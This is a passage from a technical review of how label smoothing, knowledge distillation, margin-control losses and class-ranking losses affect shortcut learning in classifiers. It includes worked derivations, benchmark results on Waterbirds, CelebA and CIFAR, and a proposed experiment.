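Heat maps gave the best results of these methods in all three tests, each of which used an artificial shortcut. All the scores on the dogs are multiples of 1/101, which suggests a test set of 101 photographs and a lead of only two photographs. The teacher in that test, the vision-language model CLIP, was also so difficult to learn from that the student's last layer had to match CLIP's outputs. In the third test, the teacher saw images whose background had been replaced with noise, so the method required a way to separate objects from backgrounds during training.

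Chormai and colleagues tested methods that match internal layers. Three established methods barely helped when every transfer image carried a digit, with accuracies between 24% and 62%. SubDistill finds the directions in each teacher layer that matter for the five bird species and matches only those. With digits on every image, it reached 86.4%, 66.9% and 58.3% for the three pairs of networks, and with digits on half the images it stayed above 91% for all three. Matching an entire layer may use up a small student's capacity on information the task doesn't need.

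Wu and colleagues tried two further constraints. Jacobian matching trains the student's outputs to respond to small input changes as the teacher's do. It sped up learning of the hard bit-string task as long as some transfer examples lacked the shortcut. Contrastive distillation, which aligns the two networks' internal representations, brought the student's outputs closest to the teacher's and reduced the preference for simple features, but it also lowered accuracy by around 40 percentage points within the fixed training time.

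### Changing the size steps or the teacher's probabilities

Students learn best from teachers close to their own size, so Cheng and colleagues distilled in stages, from the largest network to the next largest and so on. This reduced the average out-of-distribution difference between teacher and student from 7.3 to 5.9 points. Starting the student from the teacher's weights, or from the teacher's first few layers if the student was smaller, reduced it to 6.5.

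A better calibrated teacher gives the student more information about ambiguous examples than a confident one does, but the student may not learn from it. Cheng and colleagues found that their teachers' predictions were already more moderate on out-of-distribution examples, and the students did not learn this moderation. Raising the temperature is a cruder way to soften the teacher's predictions, but it helped in experiments by Kenfack and colleagues, where worst-group accuracy tended to rise with temperature up to about 10 on Waterbirds and 8 on CelebA.

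For students stronger than their teachers, Liu and colleagues propose a second round of training on the examples where the student is most confident. They replace cross-entropy with a loss that penalises confident disagreement less severely,

$$\frac{1-p_{\hat y}^{\,q}}{q},$$

where $p_{\hat y}$ is the student's probability for the teacher's label and $q$ lies between 0 and 1. As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy, and at $q = 1$ it is simply $1-p_{\hat y}$, so a wrong label from the teacher has less influence. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 comparisons, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by 21% in relative terms. With a biased teacher and balanced transfer data, selecting confident examples removed many of the shortcut-conflicting ones, which moved the transfer data back towards the mix on which the teacher had been trained.

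## When uniform smoothing favours the core feature and when the shortcut

Chidambaram and Ge's theorem describes a shortcut that hardly varies within a class. In Waterbirds and CelebA, the shortcut matches the wrong class on some training images, so both the shortcut and the core feature vary within a class, and uniform smoothing could favour either.

With two classes, the smoothed loss is lowest when every example has the same finite margin $m$ (2.94 for $\alpha = 0.1$), so smoothing favours whichever features make the margin vary least across examples.

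### A worked example with two features

Near its minimum, the smoothed loss behaves like a constant times the squared error $(\text{margin}-m)^2$. This illustration uses the squared error in its place. The label is +1 or −1. The core feature multiplied by the label has mean 1 and variance $v$. The shortcut is also +1 or −1, agrees with the label 90% of the time, and is independent of the core feature given the label. Multiplied by the label, the shortcut has mean 0.8 and variance 0.36. With weights $w_c$ on the core feature and $w_s$ on the shortcut, the average squared error is

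$$(w_c + 0.8\,w_s - m)^2 + v\,w_c^2 + 0.36\,w_s^2.$$

The first term is the penalty for missing $m$ on average, and the other two are penalties for margins that vary. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

$$w_c = \frac{0.36\,m}{0.36+v}, \qquad w_s = \frac{0.8\,v\,m}{0.36+v}.$$

The last column of the table assumes that the core feature is Gaussian within each class.

| Variance of the core feature | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Accuracy on shortcut-conflicting examples |
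|---|---|---|---|
| $v = 0$ | $m$ | 0 | 100% |
| $v = 0.09$ | $0.80m$ | $0.16m$ | 99.6% |
| $v = 1$ | $0.26m$ | $0.59m$ | 11% |

The two weights are equal at $v = 0.45$. Above that, the model misclassifies most shortcut-conflicting examples.

If the shortcut always agrees with the label, its variance is zero. If $v$ is above zero, all the weight then goes to the shortcut, as in the theorem. If $v$ is also zero, every split of the weight that adds up to $m$ gives the same loss.

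### Noise on the core feature

The variance $v$ depends on the network as well as the photographs, and it is large if the network detects a gull in only some poses.

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, used least squares (the loss in the example above) to analyse such imperfect detection as measurement noise. In their model, a hidden common cause influences both a core feature and a shortcut, but only the core feature influences the label. Least squares gives the shortcut zero weight when the measurements are exact. When the core feature is measured with noise, the shortcut gets some weight because it carries information about the core feature that the noisy measurement lacks.

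With every other coefficient and variance in their formula set to 1, noise of variance $e$ gives weights of

$$w_c = \frac{3}{3+2e}, \qquad w_s = \frac{e}{3+2e}.$$

At $e = 1$ these are 0.6 and 0.2, and beyond $e = 3$ the shortcut has the larger weight. Noise on the shortcut moves weight back to the core feature if the core feature is also noisy, but makes no difference if the core feature is exact.

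Kaushik and colleagues looked for this pattern in text. They trained a linear classifier on 1,700 film reviews in which people had marked the words that justify the verdict. It correctly classified 87.8% of new film reviews and 79.9% of Yelp reviews. When they replaced the marked words in the training reviews with random ones, accuracy fell by about 11 points on film reviews and 28.7 points on Yelp reviews. Replacing the unmarked words instead lowered accuracy by about 10 points on film reviews but raised it by 1.5 points on Yelp reviews.

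The larger loss on Yelp is consistent with the classifier relying on words such as "horror", which are associated with negative film reviews but mean little in a restaurant review. These classifiers were trained on hard labels, so the experiment is evidence that noise in the core feature matters, but it leaves open whether smoothing makes that noise matter more.

### Hard labels on the same two features

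Whether smoothing helps depends on the weights the classifier would have learned from hard labels on the same data. In the example with a Gaussian core feature, logistic regression on unlimited data learns the true log-odds, which are $2/v$ per unit of the core feature and $\log 9 = 2.20$ for the shortcut. The shortcut's weight is then $1.1v$ times the core feature's, compared with $2.2v$ times under the squared error.

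The squared error exaggerates this difference when margins vary widely, because the real smoothed loss rises only slowly for margins above $m$. For $v = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, minimising the real loss numerically gives weights of about 1.08 and 1.44, a ratio of 1.3. Accuracy on shortcut-conflicting examples is about 37%, compared with 46% for hard labels. Even an ideal classifier would use the shortcut here, since the core feature alone classifies only 84% of examples correctly, but a classifier trained with smoothing relies on it more.

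Hard labels also do better if the core feature varies but is never ambiguous. Suppose the core feature times the label is 0.7 on half the examples and 1.3 on the rest, so $v$ is again 0.09. With enough training, hard labels lead to the max-margin direction. This direction gives the shortcut no weight, because any weight on it would shrink the smallest margin among the conflicting examples. The smoothed loss still gives the shortcut about a seventh of the core's weight, because the shortcut adds margin on aligned examples whose core signal is weak.

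With label smoothing, this small model relies on the shortcut at least as much as it does with hard labels. But it has no irrelevant inputs to memorise, no shortcut much stronger than the core signal, and no limit on data or training time.

### Large margins and a loud shortcut

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) focus on these omitted conditions in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. They ask why hard-label training relies on a shortcut even when a core feature determines the label perfectly. In their linear task, the core input equals the label, so $v = 0$. The shortcut input agrees with the label 90% of the time but is ten times as large as the core input, and the other 298 inputs are random noise.

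In one experiment, a linear model was trained on 1,000 examples and tested on data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model classified every training example correctly, but its test accuracy was below 40% even after 50,000 passes through the training data. It had used the shortcut to classify the training examples where the shortcut agreed with the label, and had memorised the noise in the rest.

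Max-margin training can favour this solution because it finds the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Using the core feature alone requires a squared weight of 1, while the shortcut requires only 0.01 because it is ten times as large. Memorising $k$ conflicting examples through $d$ noise inputs adds about $4k/d$, ignoring chance overlaps between the noise vectors. For ten conflicting examples and 300 noise inputs, the total is about 0.14, well below the 1 required by the core feature. Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution relies more on the shortcut when the conflicting examples are few, the noise inputs are numerous enough and the shortcut is large enough.

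However, the trained model had about 100 conflicting examples, for which the same estimate gives about 1.35, so the max-margin solution should favour the core feature. That run probably failed more because of slow training, in which the large-magnitude shortcut dominates the early gradients and later gradients become tiny.

Puli and colleagues prove that a model with exactly the same margin on every example must put all its weight on the core input if there are fewer inputs than examples. Weight on the shortcut would raise some margins and lower others, and random noise cannot cancel the difference on every example. The result corresponds to the first row of the two-feature table and depends on the core feature being constant within each class.

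### How closely margin control resembles label smoothing

Puli and colleagues designed or adopted four "margin control" losses, which fall as the margin grows to some point and then rise. Spectral decoupling adds a penalty proportional to the squared output, and marg-log adds one proportional to $\log(1+\text{output}^2)$. σ-damp shrinks large margins before they enter the ordinary loss. σ-stitch uses the ordinary loss up to a threshold margin and the mirror image of that loss beyond the threshold.

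They did not test label smoothing, but its two-class loss has the same general shape. Since $\log\sigma(-\text{margin}) = \log\sigma(\text{margin}) - \text{margin}$, it simplifies to

$$-\log\sigma(\text{margin}) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\text{margin}.$$

The table compares the slopes of the losses, with each loss's minimum set at a margin of 2.94. Training raises the margin where the slope is negative and lowers it where the slope is positive.

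| Loss | Slope at margin −2 | Slope at margin 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | −0.88 | −0.0003 |
| Label smoothing, $\alpha = 0.1$ | −0.83 | 0.05 |
| Spectral decoupling | −0.91 | 0.14 |
| marg-log | −0.95 | 0.02 |
| σ-damp | −0.71 | 0.03 |
| σ-stitch | −0.88 | 0.89 |

Label smoothing opposes a large margin more strongly than marg-log and σ-damp do, but far less than σ-stitch. On a misclassified example, spectral decoupling and marg-log strengthen the correction because they pull the output towards zero from either side. Smoothing weakens the correction slightly, and σ-damp weakens it more. If margin control works because its losses have a minimum at a finite margin, label smoothing should share at least some of the benefit.

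In the linear task, spectral decoupling, marg-log and σ-stitch brought test accuracy to 100% within 5,000 passes. Weight decay reached only about 50%, in a version of the task with 800 inputs. This is consistent with weight decay making a classifier rely on strong signals, since the shortcut in this task is strong.

### Margin control on Waterbirds and CelebA

Puli and colleagues then trained networks on the standard benchmarks, using group labels in the validation set to choose the settings. The figures are worst-group accuracies averaged over two runs.

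| Worst-group accuracy (%) | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 70.8 | 72.8 | 60.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | 80.5 | 81.4 | 69.9 |
| marg-log | 78.2 | 82.8 | 68.4 |
| σ-damp | 78.6 | 79.4 | 69.6 |
| σ-stitch | 75.9 | 81.1 | 67.8 |

All four losses outperformed hard labels on all three datasets, including when the researchers chose settings by accuracy averaged over the classes, without using group labels. The gains on CelebA then grew to between 13 and 19 points, mostly because the score with hard labels fell to 57.5%.

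These results are the best available reason to think that uniform smoothing might help on natural images. But unlike ordinary label smoothing, the losses had separate settings for each class. In CelebA's training set, 15% of people are blond (24% of women and 2% of men), according to *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021). A loss that treats the two hair colours differently can raise the score for "blond" on every portrait, which would help with blond men even if the network relied on gender as much as before. Puli and colleagues do not separate this effect from that of more uniform margins.

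The hard-label baseline is also unstable. On CelebA its worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and weight decay, and the best model came from an early stage of a run in which both were large. That model's loss was about 0.4 on both shortcut-aligned and shortcut-conflicting examples. Puli and colleagues argue that unstable training had kept the margins from growing, much as the loss functions they propose do. If so, a well-tuned hard-label network already has part of the benefit, and smoothing would add less.

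### Gradient starvation and penalties on logits

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) introduced spectral decoupling in *Gradient Starvation* and gave a different account of why it works. They argue that once one feature is enough to classify an example confidently, the example's other features get too little gradient to develop. For a two-class model of a very wide network, with two coupled features of unequal strength, they prove that strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

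Their remedy replaces weight decay with a penalty on the squared logit $z$, giving the loss

$$-\log\sigma(y z) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,z^2.$$

In their analysis, the examples then no longer affect one another's training, so a strong feature cannot stop the network from learning a weak one. Label smoothing resembles this penalty in that the gradient does not approach zero as the margin grows, so an example whose margin differs from $m$ keeps contributing. But an example that the shortcut has brought to exactly $m$ contributes no gradient, so smoothing does not push the network to learn the bird from it.

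Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on a coloured version of MNIST, where the task is to separate digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so the digit's shape predicted the label at most 75% of the time. Colour agreed with the label on 90% of the images in one half of the training data and 80% in the other, but on only 10% of the test images. Test accuracy was 23.7% with hard labels and 68.4% with the penalty, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey images.

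The penalised network had still learned colour. On blank images that showed only a colour, both networks scored 9.4%, which means they followed the colour almost every time. The penalised network was less confident about colour, so shape could outweigh it when both were present.

Neither the penalty nor more uniform margins fully explains this success. Colour agrees with the training labels 85% of the time on average and shape only 75%, so a network that minimised the penalised loss would classify by colour whenever the two disagreed and reach about 85% training accuracy. The actual figure was 70.0%, so the network had evidently not reached that minimum. Pezeshki and colleagues tuned the settings on the test data, as was usual for this task, and they present the result only as a test of how much control the penalty offers.

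A version of the penalty that pulls each logit towards a target $\gamma$ instead of zero, by adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}(z-\gamma)^2$ to the loss, raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA from 40.35% to 83.24% over ten runs, while average accuracy fell from 94.61% to 91.64%. This penalty is close to the squared error in the two-feature example, but each class has its own $\lambda$ and $\gamma$. In label smoothing, $\alpha$ sets both, and they are symmetrical between the classes.

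The gain of 43 points overstates what the penalty adds. Puli and colleagues found that spectral decoupling improved on a tuned baseline by 8.6 points on the same dataset. They also dispute the theory behind the penalty. The proof requires training examples to be nearly orthogonal, but the penalty still works in their linear task, where any two examples that share a label and a large-magnitude shortcut are strongly aligned. They attribute its success there to uniform margins.

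### Direct tests of uniform smoothing

The closest recent test of label smoothing itself is Kudo's *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025). An information bottleneck is a representation that keeps as much information about the label as possible while discarding information about the input. Kudo proves that label smoothing gives optimal compression of this kind in the model's output, provided the model is flexible enough and no input appears with two different labels.

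Kudo argues that compression should remove redundant features, such as the background once the animal's shape is known. But if the background predicts every training label, the shape is also redundant once the background is known, so a compressed output could come from either feature. The proof covers only the output, and Kudo acknowledges that the internal layers could still contain redundant information.

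Kudo covered part of each CIFAR-10 photograph with a randomly chosen handwritten digit, then used a second classifier to identify the digit from the trained network's last internal layer. The second classifier was much less accurate when the network had been trained with smoothing. Each setting was run five times. The digit was unrelated to the label, so it was a distraction rather than a shortcut.

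A second experiment used a redundant feature that did predict the label. Each image contained one whole handwritten digit and 12 randomly cropped pieces of the same digit. Heat maps showed that the hard-label network responded to both, while the network trained with $\alpha = 0.1$ responded only to the whole digit. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 97.99% and 98.05%. The two-feature example predicts this outcome, because a whole digit is a steadier signal of its class than a random fragment. If birds in many poses appeared against a steady background, the example would predict that smoothing favours the background. Kudo did not test images whose fragments came from a different digit, so it is unknown how smoothing affects accuracy when the redundant feature is misleading.

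There seem to be no published measurements of how uniform smoothing affects worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA or similar benchmarks. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) compares methods on six datasets, including these two, but does not include label smoothing as a baseline.

### An experiment that would decide the question

The experiment would separately vary how reliably the background predicts the label and how much the bird signal varies within a class. *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling* rebuilds Waterbirds with different shares of matching backgrounds, which gives a range for the first variable. The table lists its results for ordinary training beside the value of $v$ at which the two weights in the squared-error example are equal. Below this value, the core feature has the larger weight.

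| Matching backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, ordinary training (%) | Core variance at equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4 | 2.10 |
| 80% | 83.4 | 1.07 |
| 90% | 76.4 | 0.45 |
| 95% | 71.3 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 48.7 | 0.04 |
| 100% | 30.3 | 0 |

One could vary the bird signal by building one version of the dataset from a few species of similar size and pose, and another from many species cut out at different sizes. Both would have the same variety of backgrounds. One would then train classifiers with several values of $\alpha$, including zero, tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each value. The two classes should be the same size, so that a shift towards one class is not mistaken for weaker reliance on the background.

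If the variance account is right, smoothing should do worst relative to hard labels when the birds vary and the backgrounds are highly reliable, and any gain should appear when the birds are uniform. If smoothing helps in every version, finite margins or gradient starvation would be a better explanation. If it hurts in every version, the pessimistic results from small models would extend to practical ones.

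Retraining the last layer and measuring worst-group accuracy again would show whether smoothing changes the features that a network learns or only how its last layer weighs them. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) uses this method to separate the two effects. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below the best setting, but the highest after it. Results for smoothing could reverse in a similar way.

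The experiment would need about 16 runs per setting for a three-point difference to equal two standard errors, assuming the standard deviation of 4.2 points that Luo and colleagues found on Waterbirds.

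## Whether the order of the class probabilities matters

Softening a label lowers the probability of the true class but usually leaves it highest, so a student might become less confident without becoming less accurate. Keeping the true class first is a separate property from preserving the ranking of the other classes. A smoothed label has only the first property because all the wrong classes tie, while a teacher's output can have both.

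### Keeping the true class on top

Some images are ambiguous, so the true probability $p_k$ of each class lies between 0 and 1. A model that can represent any function learns these probabilities from enough hard labels. With label smoothing, its best prediction becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,p_k+\frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Label smoothing multiplies every class probability by the same positive number and adds the same constant, so the ranking stays the same for any $\alpha$ below 1. With $\alpha=0.1$, probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0.48, 0.30 and 0.21. The most probable class doesn't change, so the best possible classifier makes the same decisions as it would without smoothing.

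Label smoothing is also equivalent to a kind of label noise. If we replace each training label, with probability $\alpha$, by a class drawn at random from all $K$, the average label is the smoothed label. Since cross-entropy is linear in the target, the average loss is also the smoothed loss. With two classes and $\alpha=0.1$, smoothing the bird labels amounts to flipping 5% of them, whatever the background. Despite this equivalence, Lukasik and colleagues (2020) find in *Does Label Smoothing Mitigate Label Noise?* that smoothing copes with noisy labels about as well as methods designed to correct for the noise. Similarly, a target of 0.6 on shortcut-aligned birds amounts to flipping 40% of their labels and leaving the other birds' labels unchanged.

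We can learn little about shortcuts from the guarantee about the best classifier. In the two-feature example with a core variance of 1, smoothing lowered a linear model's accuracy on shortcut-conflicting examples from 46% to 37%, even though every target gave the true class the highest probability. The logit of the best smoothed prediction levels off at 2.94 however strong the evidence becomes, but a linear model's logit cannot level off. A more flexible model's logit could, and that model would score 46% with or without smoothing. If the background matches the bird in every training image, a bird classifier and a background classifier rank the classes identically on all of them, so the guarantee gives no reason to prefer either.

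Temperature and power scaling also preserve the order of the class probabilities within each target, including the scaled targets of confidence regularisation at any bias weight below 1. But they can change the order once targets are averaged, which matters when a student cannot distinguish certain images. Suppose a teacher gives "waterbird" probabilities of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.01 for three photographs with the same background. A student that uses only the background learns their average, 0.54, and predicts "waterbird". At $T=4$ the targets become 0.59, 0.59 and 0.24, their average drops to 0.47, and the student predicts "landbird", although each target keeps its order. The same effect explains why the background-only student in the earlier bird illustration reversed its predictions once the target on aligned images fell below about 0.56. Smoothing can't cause this reversal, because averaging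 smoothed targets gives the same result as smoothing their average.

### Soft labels that usually rank a wrong class first

The true class may not even need to come first. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Biased Soft Labels*, ask only that it appear among the $k$ most probable classes often enough. If $\Omega_k$ is the set of those classes, they define an unreliability degree $\Delta$ and an ambiguity degree $\gamma$:

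$$\Delta=\Pr(y\notin\Omega_k),\qquad \gamma=\sup_{i\neq y}\Pr(i\in\Omega_k).$$

The first is the probability that the true class is missing from the top $k$. The second is the highest probability that any particular wrong class appears in it.

Their condition for a student to learn the task from a finite training set is $\Delta+\gamma<1$, which means that the true class must appear in the top $k$ (probability $1-\Delta$) more often than any single wrong class (probability at most $\gamma$). A stricter condition, $\gamma<1-\Delta/(1-\Delta)$, ensures that the best classifier for the soft labels is also the best for the true ones. If the true class is missing from the top $k$ 30% of the time, a wrong class can appear there up to 70% of the time under the first condition and up to 57% under the second. The first condition is better read as a plausible threshold than as a proved one, because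 the theorem's training-set size comes out negative when $\Delta$ is below one half and the target error is small.

To test the idea, Yuan and colleagues deliberately trained bad teachers. They penalised a teacher for ranking the true class first, compensated when that class fell out of the top four, and added three random wrong classes as further targets. The resulting soft labels were less than 30% accurate and gave the true class an average probability of around 0.2. The researchers reported that students trained on these labels still performed adequately, though less well on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10.

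In another experiment, each CIFAR-10 image came with a set of equally probable candidate classes, which did not always include the true class. The table gives the students' accuracy in per cent. The same network reached 95.29% when trained on the true labels.

| True class missing ($\Delta$) | $\gamma=0.1$ | $\gamma=0.3$ | $\gamma=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.98 | 93.38 | 91.94 |
| 30% | 90.38 | 88.59 | 86.28 |
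| 50% | 85.11 | 82.05 | 77.95 |

Even in the last cell, where neither condition holds, the student's accuracy is above three quarters. But the students also updated the soft labels with their own predictions after every epoch, so this self-correction accounts for some of that accuracy.

These results offer little reassurance about biased teachers, because the errors that shortcuts cause aren't random. A teacher that classifies Waterbirds purely by the background is wrong on 5% of the training images. With $k=1$ this gives $\Delta=0.05$, and $\gamma$ is also 0.05 if it is averaged over each class. Both conditions then appear to hold easily, but a student that copies this teacher will misclassify every bird on the wrong background. The formal definition avoids this mistake by taking the highest probability over individual images as well as classes. This teacher always ranks "landbird" first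 for the gull in the bamboo forest, so $\gamma$ is 1 and the conditions fail. Soft labels can therefore be wrong very often without much harm, provided they aren't consistently wrong on the same kind of image.

### What happens when the wrong classes change places

A smoothed label over $K$ classes determines the order of only the $K-1$ pairs that include the true class, whereas a teacher's output orders every pair. Those $K-1$ pairs are $2/K$ of the total, or 2% with a hundred classes.

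In *Born-Again Neural Networks*, Furlanello, Lipton and colleagues (2018) tested whether the order of the lower class probabilities helps. They trained DenseNet image classifiers on CIFAR-100, then trained students with the same architecture on these teachers' outputs. For some students, they kept the teacher's highest probability in place and randomly permuted the others. This preserved the teacher's confidence and the sizes of the remaining probabilities, but removed the information about which classes those probabilities belonged to. They trained a third group of students on hard labels weighted by the teacher's confidence.

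| Test error on CIFAR-100 (%) | Teacher | Full distillation | Permuted | Weighted hard labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 16.95 | 17.84 | 17.84 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.69 | 17.43 | 17.42 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.36 | 16.84 | 17.16 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.00 | 16.34 | 17.12 |

Full distillation lowered the error by 0.99 points on average, and the permuted version lowered it by 0.38. By this measure, somewhat more than half of the benefit depended on the right classes getting the right probabilities. The exact share is uncertain because results varied between runs. When Furlanello and colleagues repeated full distillation with another random seed, the smallest network's error was 17.61% instead of 16.95%, which is not far from the permuted result.

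If a new permutation is drawn each time, the permuted targets give every wrong class the same probability on average. The test then compares distillation with a form of label smoothing in which the amount of smoothing depends on the teacher's confidence in each image.

A follow-up, *Introspective Learning by Distilling Knowledge from Online Self-explanation* (Gu, Wu and Tresp, 2020), used smaller networks on CIFAR-10, with five runs per setting. A student with eight convolutional layers reached 86.86% accuracy with hard labels, 87.73% with permuted targets and 88.48% with the teacher's full output. A student with six layers reached 85.18%, 86.30% and 86.55%. Permuted targets gave about half of the full output's improvement over hard labels for the eight-layer student and about four fifths for the six-layer student, where the remaining difference is within the noise.

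Gu and colleagues also tested whether the confidence weights helped, by shuffling them among the images in each batch and, in another control, drawing them at random. The shuffled weights did slightly better than the real ones for both students (87.41% against 87.03%, and 85.74% against 85.65%), so the teacher's confidence was evidently not a useful way to choose which examples to emphasise. The weights that helped on HANS came from a model restricted to the shortcut, so this result doesn't count against them.

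### Losses that teach the ranking directly

The permutation tests suggest that the ranking has some value, and several groups have tried to make better use of it. Ordinary distillation barely teaches the student the order of the least likely classes. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 at $T=1$ and the student reverses them, the gradient on each logit has a magnitude of only 0.001.

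In *Efficient and Robust Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher*, Niu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used Spearman's correlation to compare how the student and teacher rank the classes. The correlation rose during training but stayed low, and on CIFAR-100 the two rankings were almost unrelated. The discrepancy grew with the size of the teacher. To reduce it, they added Spearman's correlation to a loss based on Pearson's, which compares the output values rather than their ranks. With a hundred classes, though, most ranks belong to classes with almost no probability. A student could learn from an image of a dog that wolves look similar, yet still have a poor rank correlation because it orders improbable classes, such as teapot and bridge, differently from the teacher.

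Another measure of agreement is Kendall's $\tau$. It counts the pairs of classes that teacher and student put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the number of pairs:

$$\tau=\frac{P_{\text{same}}-P_{\text{opposite}}}{K(K-1)/2}.$$

If the teacher ranks the classes BMW, garbage truck, carrot, and the student ranks them BMW, carrot, garbage truck, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so Kendall's $\tau$ is $1/3$. Guan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss*, turn this count into a loss. A count has no useful gradient, so they replace the sign of each logit difference with $\tanh(k\cdot\text{difference})$, which approaches the pure count as $k$ grows. The loss needs no temperature, since temperature doesn't affect the order of the logits.

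Adding the ranking loss to standard distillation on CIFAR-100 improved accuracy by 0.3 to 3.1 points across all nine pairs of networks tested. Replacing the usual distillation loss with it improved accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points in all five pairs where this was tried, and using both losses was better still. These effects are larger than those in the permutation tests, but they don't isolate the effect of the order of the wrong classes. The loss also rewards the student for putting the teacher's top class first, and for moderate values of $k$ it still responds to the size of small differences.

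Guan and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of class order by applying the loss only to the most probable or the least probable 10%, 30% or 50% of classes. Applying it to the least probable classes helped about as much as applying it to the most probable, and in one pair of networks it helped more. They conclude that the least probable classes contain rich knowledge. Another possible explanation is that almost any additional constraint on the logits would help, which training with a shuffled ranking could test.

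### Correcting or masking a wrong ranking

A teacher's ranking of the classes is worth copying only where it is correct. If an image is a mix of 70% panda and 30% cat, a sensible target ranks panda first, cat second and every other class below. Cui and Yan (2021) found in *Isotonic Data Augmentation for Knowledge Distillation* that their teachers frequently broke this kind of order on mixed images, and that for some images neither original class was in the top two.

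They repair such targets with isotonic regression, which finds the closest set of values, by squared error, that obeys a required order. Suppose the teacher gives tiger 0.40, panda 0.30, fox 0.20 and cat 0.10. Cat must be at least as high as tiger, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.25. Panda is now the highest at 0.30, and fox is already below cat at 0.20, so neither changes.

On CIFAR-100 with Mixup, the repaired targets raised average accuracy across eight pairs of networks from 79.50% to 79.93%. A looser version, which penalises the student for breaking the order but leaves the teacher's outputs uncorrected, reached 80.28%. On ImageNet the repair gained 0.9 points. Accuracy also rose steadily as Cui and Yan corrected a larger share of the mixed images, which is good evidence that the violations had been harmful. But the method sets no order among classes absent from the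 image, so its success is stronger evidence for ranking the right classes above the wrong ones than for any ranking of the wrong ones.

Masking instead discards the doubtful part of the ranking. In *Knowledge Distillation with Refined Logits*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) remove the true class and every class that the teacher ranks at or above it, rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and train the student to match only those. Suppose a teacher, given the image of the gull in the bamboo forest, assigns warbler 0.50, gull 0.25, tern 0.20 and wren 0.05. Matching this output would train the student to rank warbler first, which conflicts with the hard label, gull. With warbler and gull masked, the student has to match only the 4 to 1 ratio of tern to wren. It can rank gull first without affecting this match, and it still learns that a gull looks more like a tern than a wren. A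 separate loss term moves the student's probability for the true class towards the teacher's highest probability, here 0.50.

Swapping the top two values would also put gull first, but it would leave warbler second, ahead of tern. Sun and colleagues argue that such corrections damage the relationships between classes, and their results are consistent with this. For one pair of networks on CIFAR-100, accuracy was 73.33% with standard distillation, 73.46% with swapping and 76.64% with their method.

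Most of that gain does not come from masking the teacher's mistakes. An earlier method that always masks only the true class reached 76.32%. The two methods are equivalent when the teacher is always right, as it nearly is on the CIFAR-100 training images. The difference between them was larger in one of two ImageNet comparisons (0.7 points) and when the teacher was weaker than the student (0.4 to 0.7 points). Masking wrong rankings therefore helps most when the teacher produces many of them, but the gains are still modest.

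### Rankings on unfamiliar inputs

All these experiments test students on images similar to the training images. The ranking of the classes could be more informative on images unlike those. If a network confidently classifies an unfamiliar object as a dog but doesn't rank wolf and coyote close behind, something is probably wrong.

RankOOD, an earlier detector based on this idea, trains a network to reproduce one typical ranking for each class. In *Mining the Shadows*, Denipitiyage, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out that this ignores differences between images of the same class, and they propose a distillation loss that uses the teacher's output for each image. The loss first compares the full probabilities of teacher and student, as ordinary distillation does. It then removes one class, sampled according to the teacher's probabilities, rescales the rest and compares again, repeating until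 no classes remain. Suppose the teacher gives 0.766 to BMW, 0.171 to garbage truck and 0.063 to carrot. If BMW is removed first, the other two rescale to 0.73 and 0.27, and the gap between them grows from about 0.11 to 0.46.

The table gives the percentage of unfamiliar images that a detector accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones, so lower figures are better. The unfamiliar images are relatively similar to the training data.

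| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 61.3 | 54.7 | 54.8 |
| One ranking per class (RankOOD) | 36.4 | 59.5 | 54.2 |
| Self-distillation | 31.3 | 54.5 | 54.2 |
| New loss (PL-KD) | 30.1 | 53.1 | 51.6 |

The new loss is best in every column, but ordinary self-distillation already provides 30 of the 31 points gained on CIFAR-10. The explicit ranking adds 1 to 3 points. It also avoids RankOOD's drop in accuracy on ImageNet-200, where the new loss classifies 87.5% of familiar images correctly and RankOOD 84.7%.

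Denipitiyage and colleagues support the idea with a model in which a familiar image has features specific to its class, features shared with similar classes, and a background. An unfamiliar image has only a weaker version of one class's specific features. For a linear classifier trained with squared error, they prove that the average ranking of the wrong classes on unfamiliar images is the reverse of the usual one. Roughly, the features that dogs share with wolves raise the wolf score on pictures of dogs, and training compensates by giving the dog-specific features a negative weight for "wolf". An object with only the dog-specific features then gets an unusually low wolf score. They add that noise can obscure this signal, and prove that self-distillation strengthens it.

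A photograph whose shortcut feature conflicts with its class fits neither description. For example, the gull in the bamboo forest has all the features of a gull but the background of another class. Denipitiyage and colleagues leave the study of familiar classes under changed conditions to future work.

### Rankings that encode the shortcut

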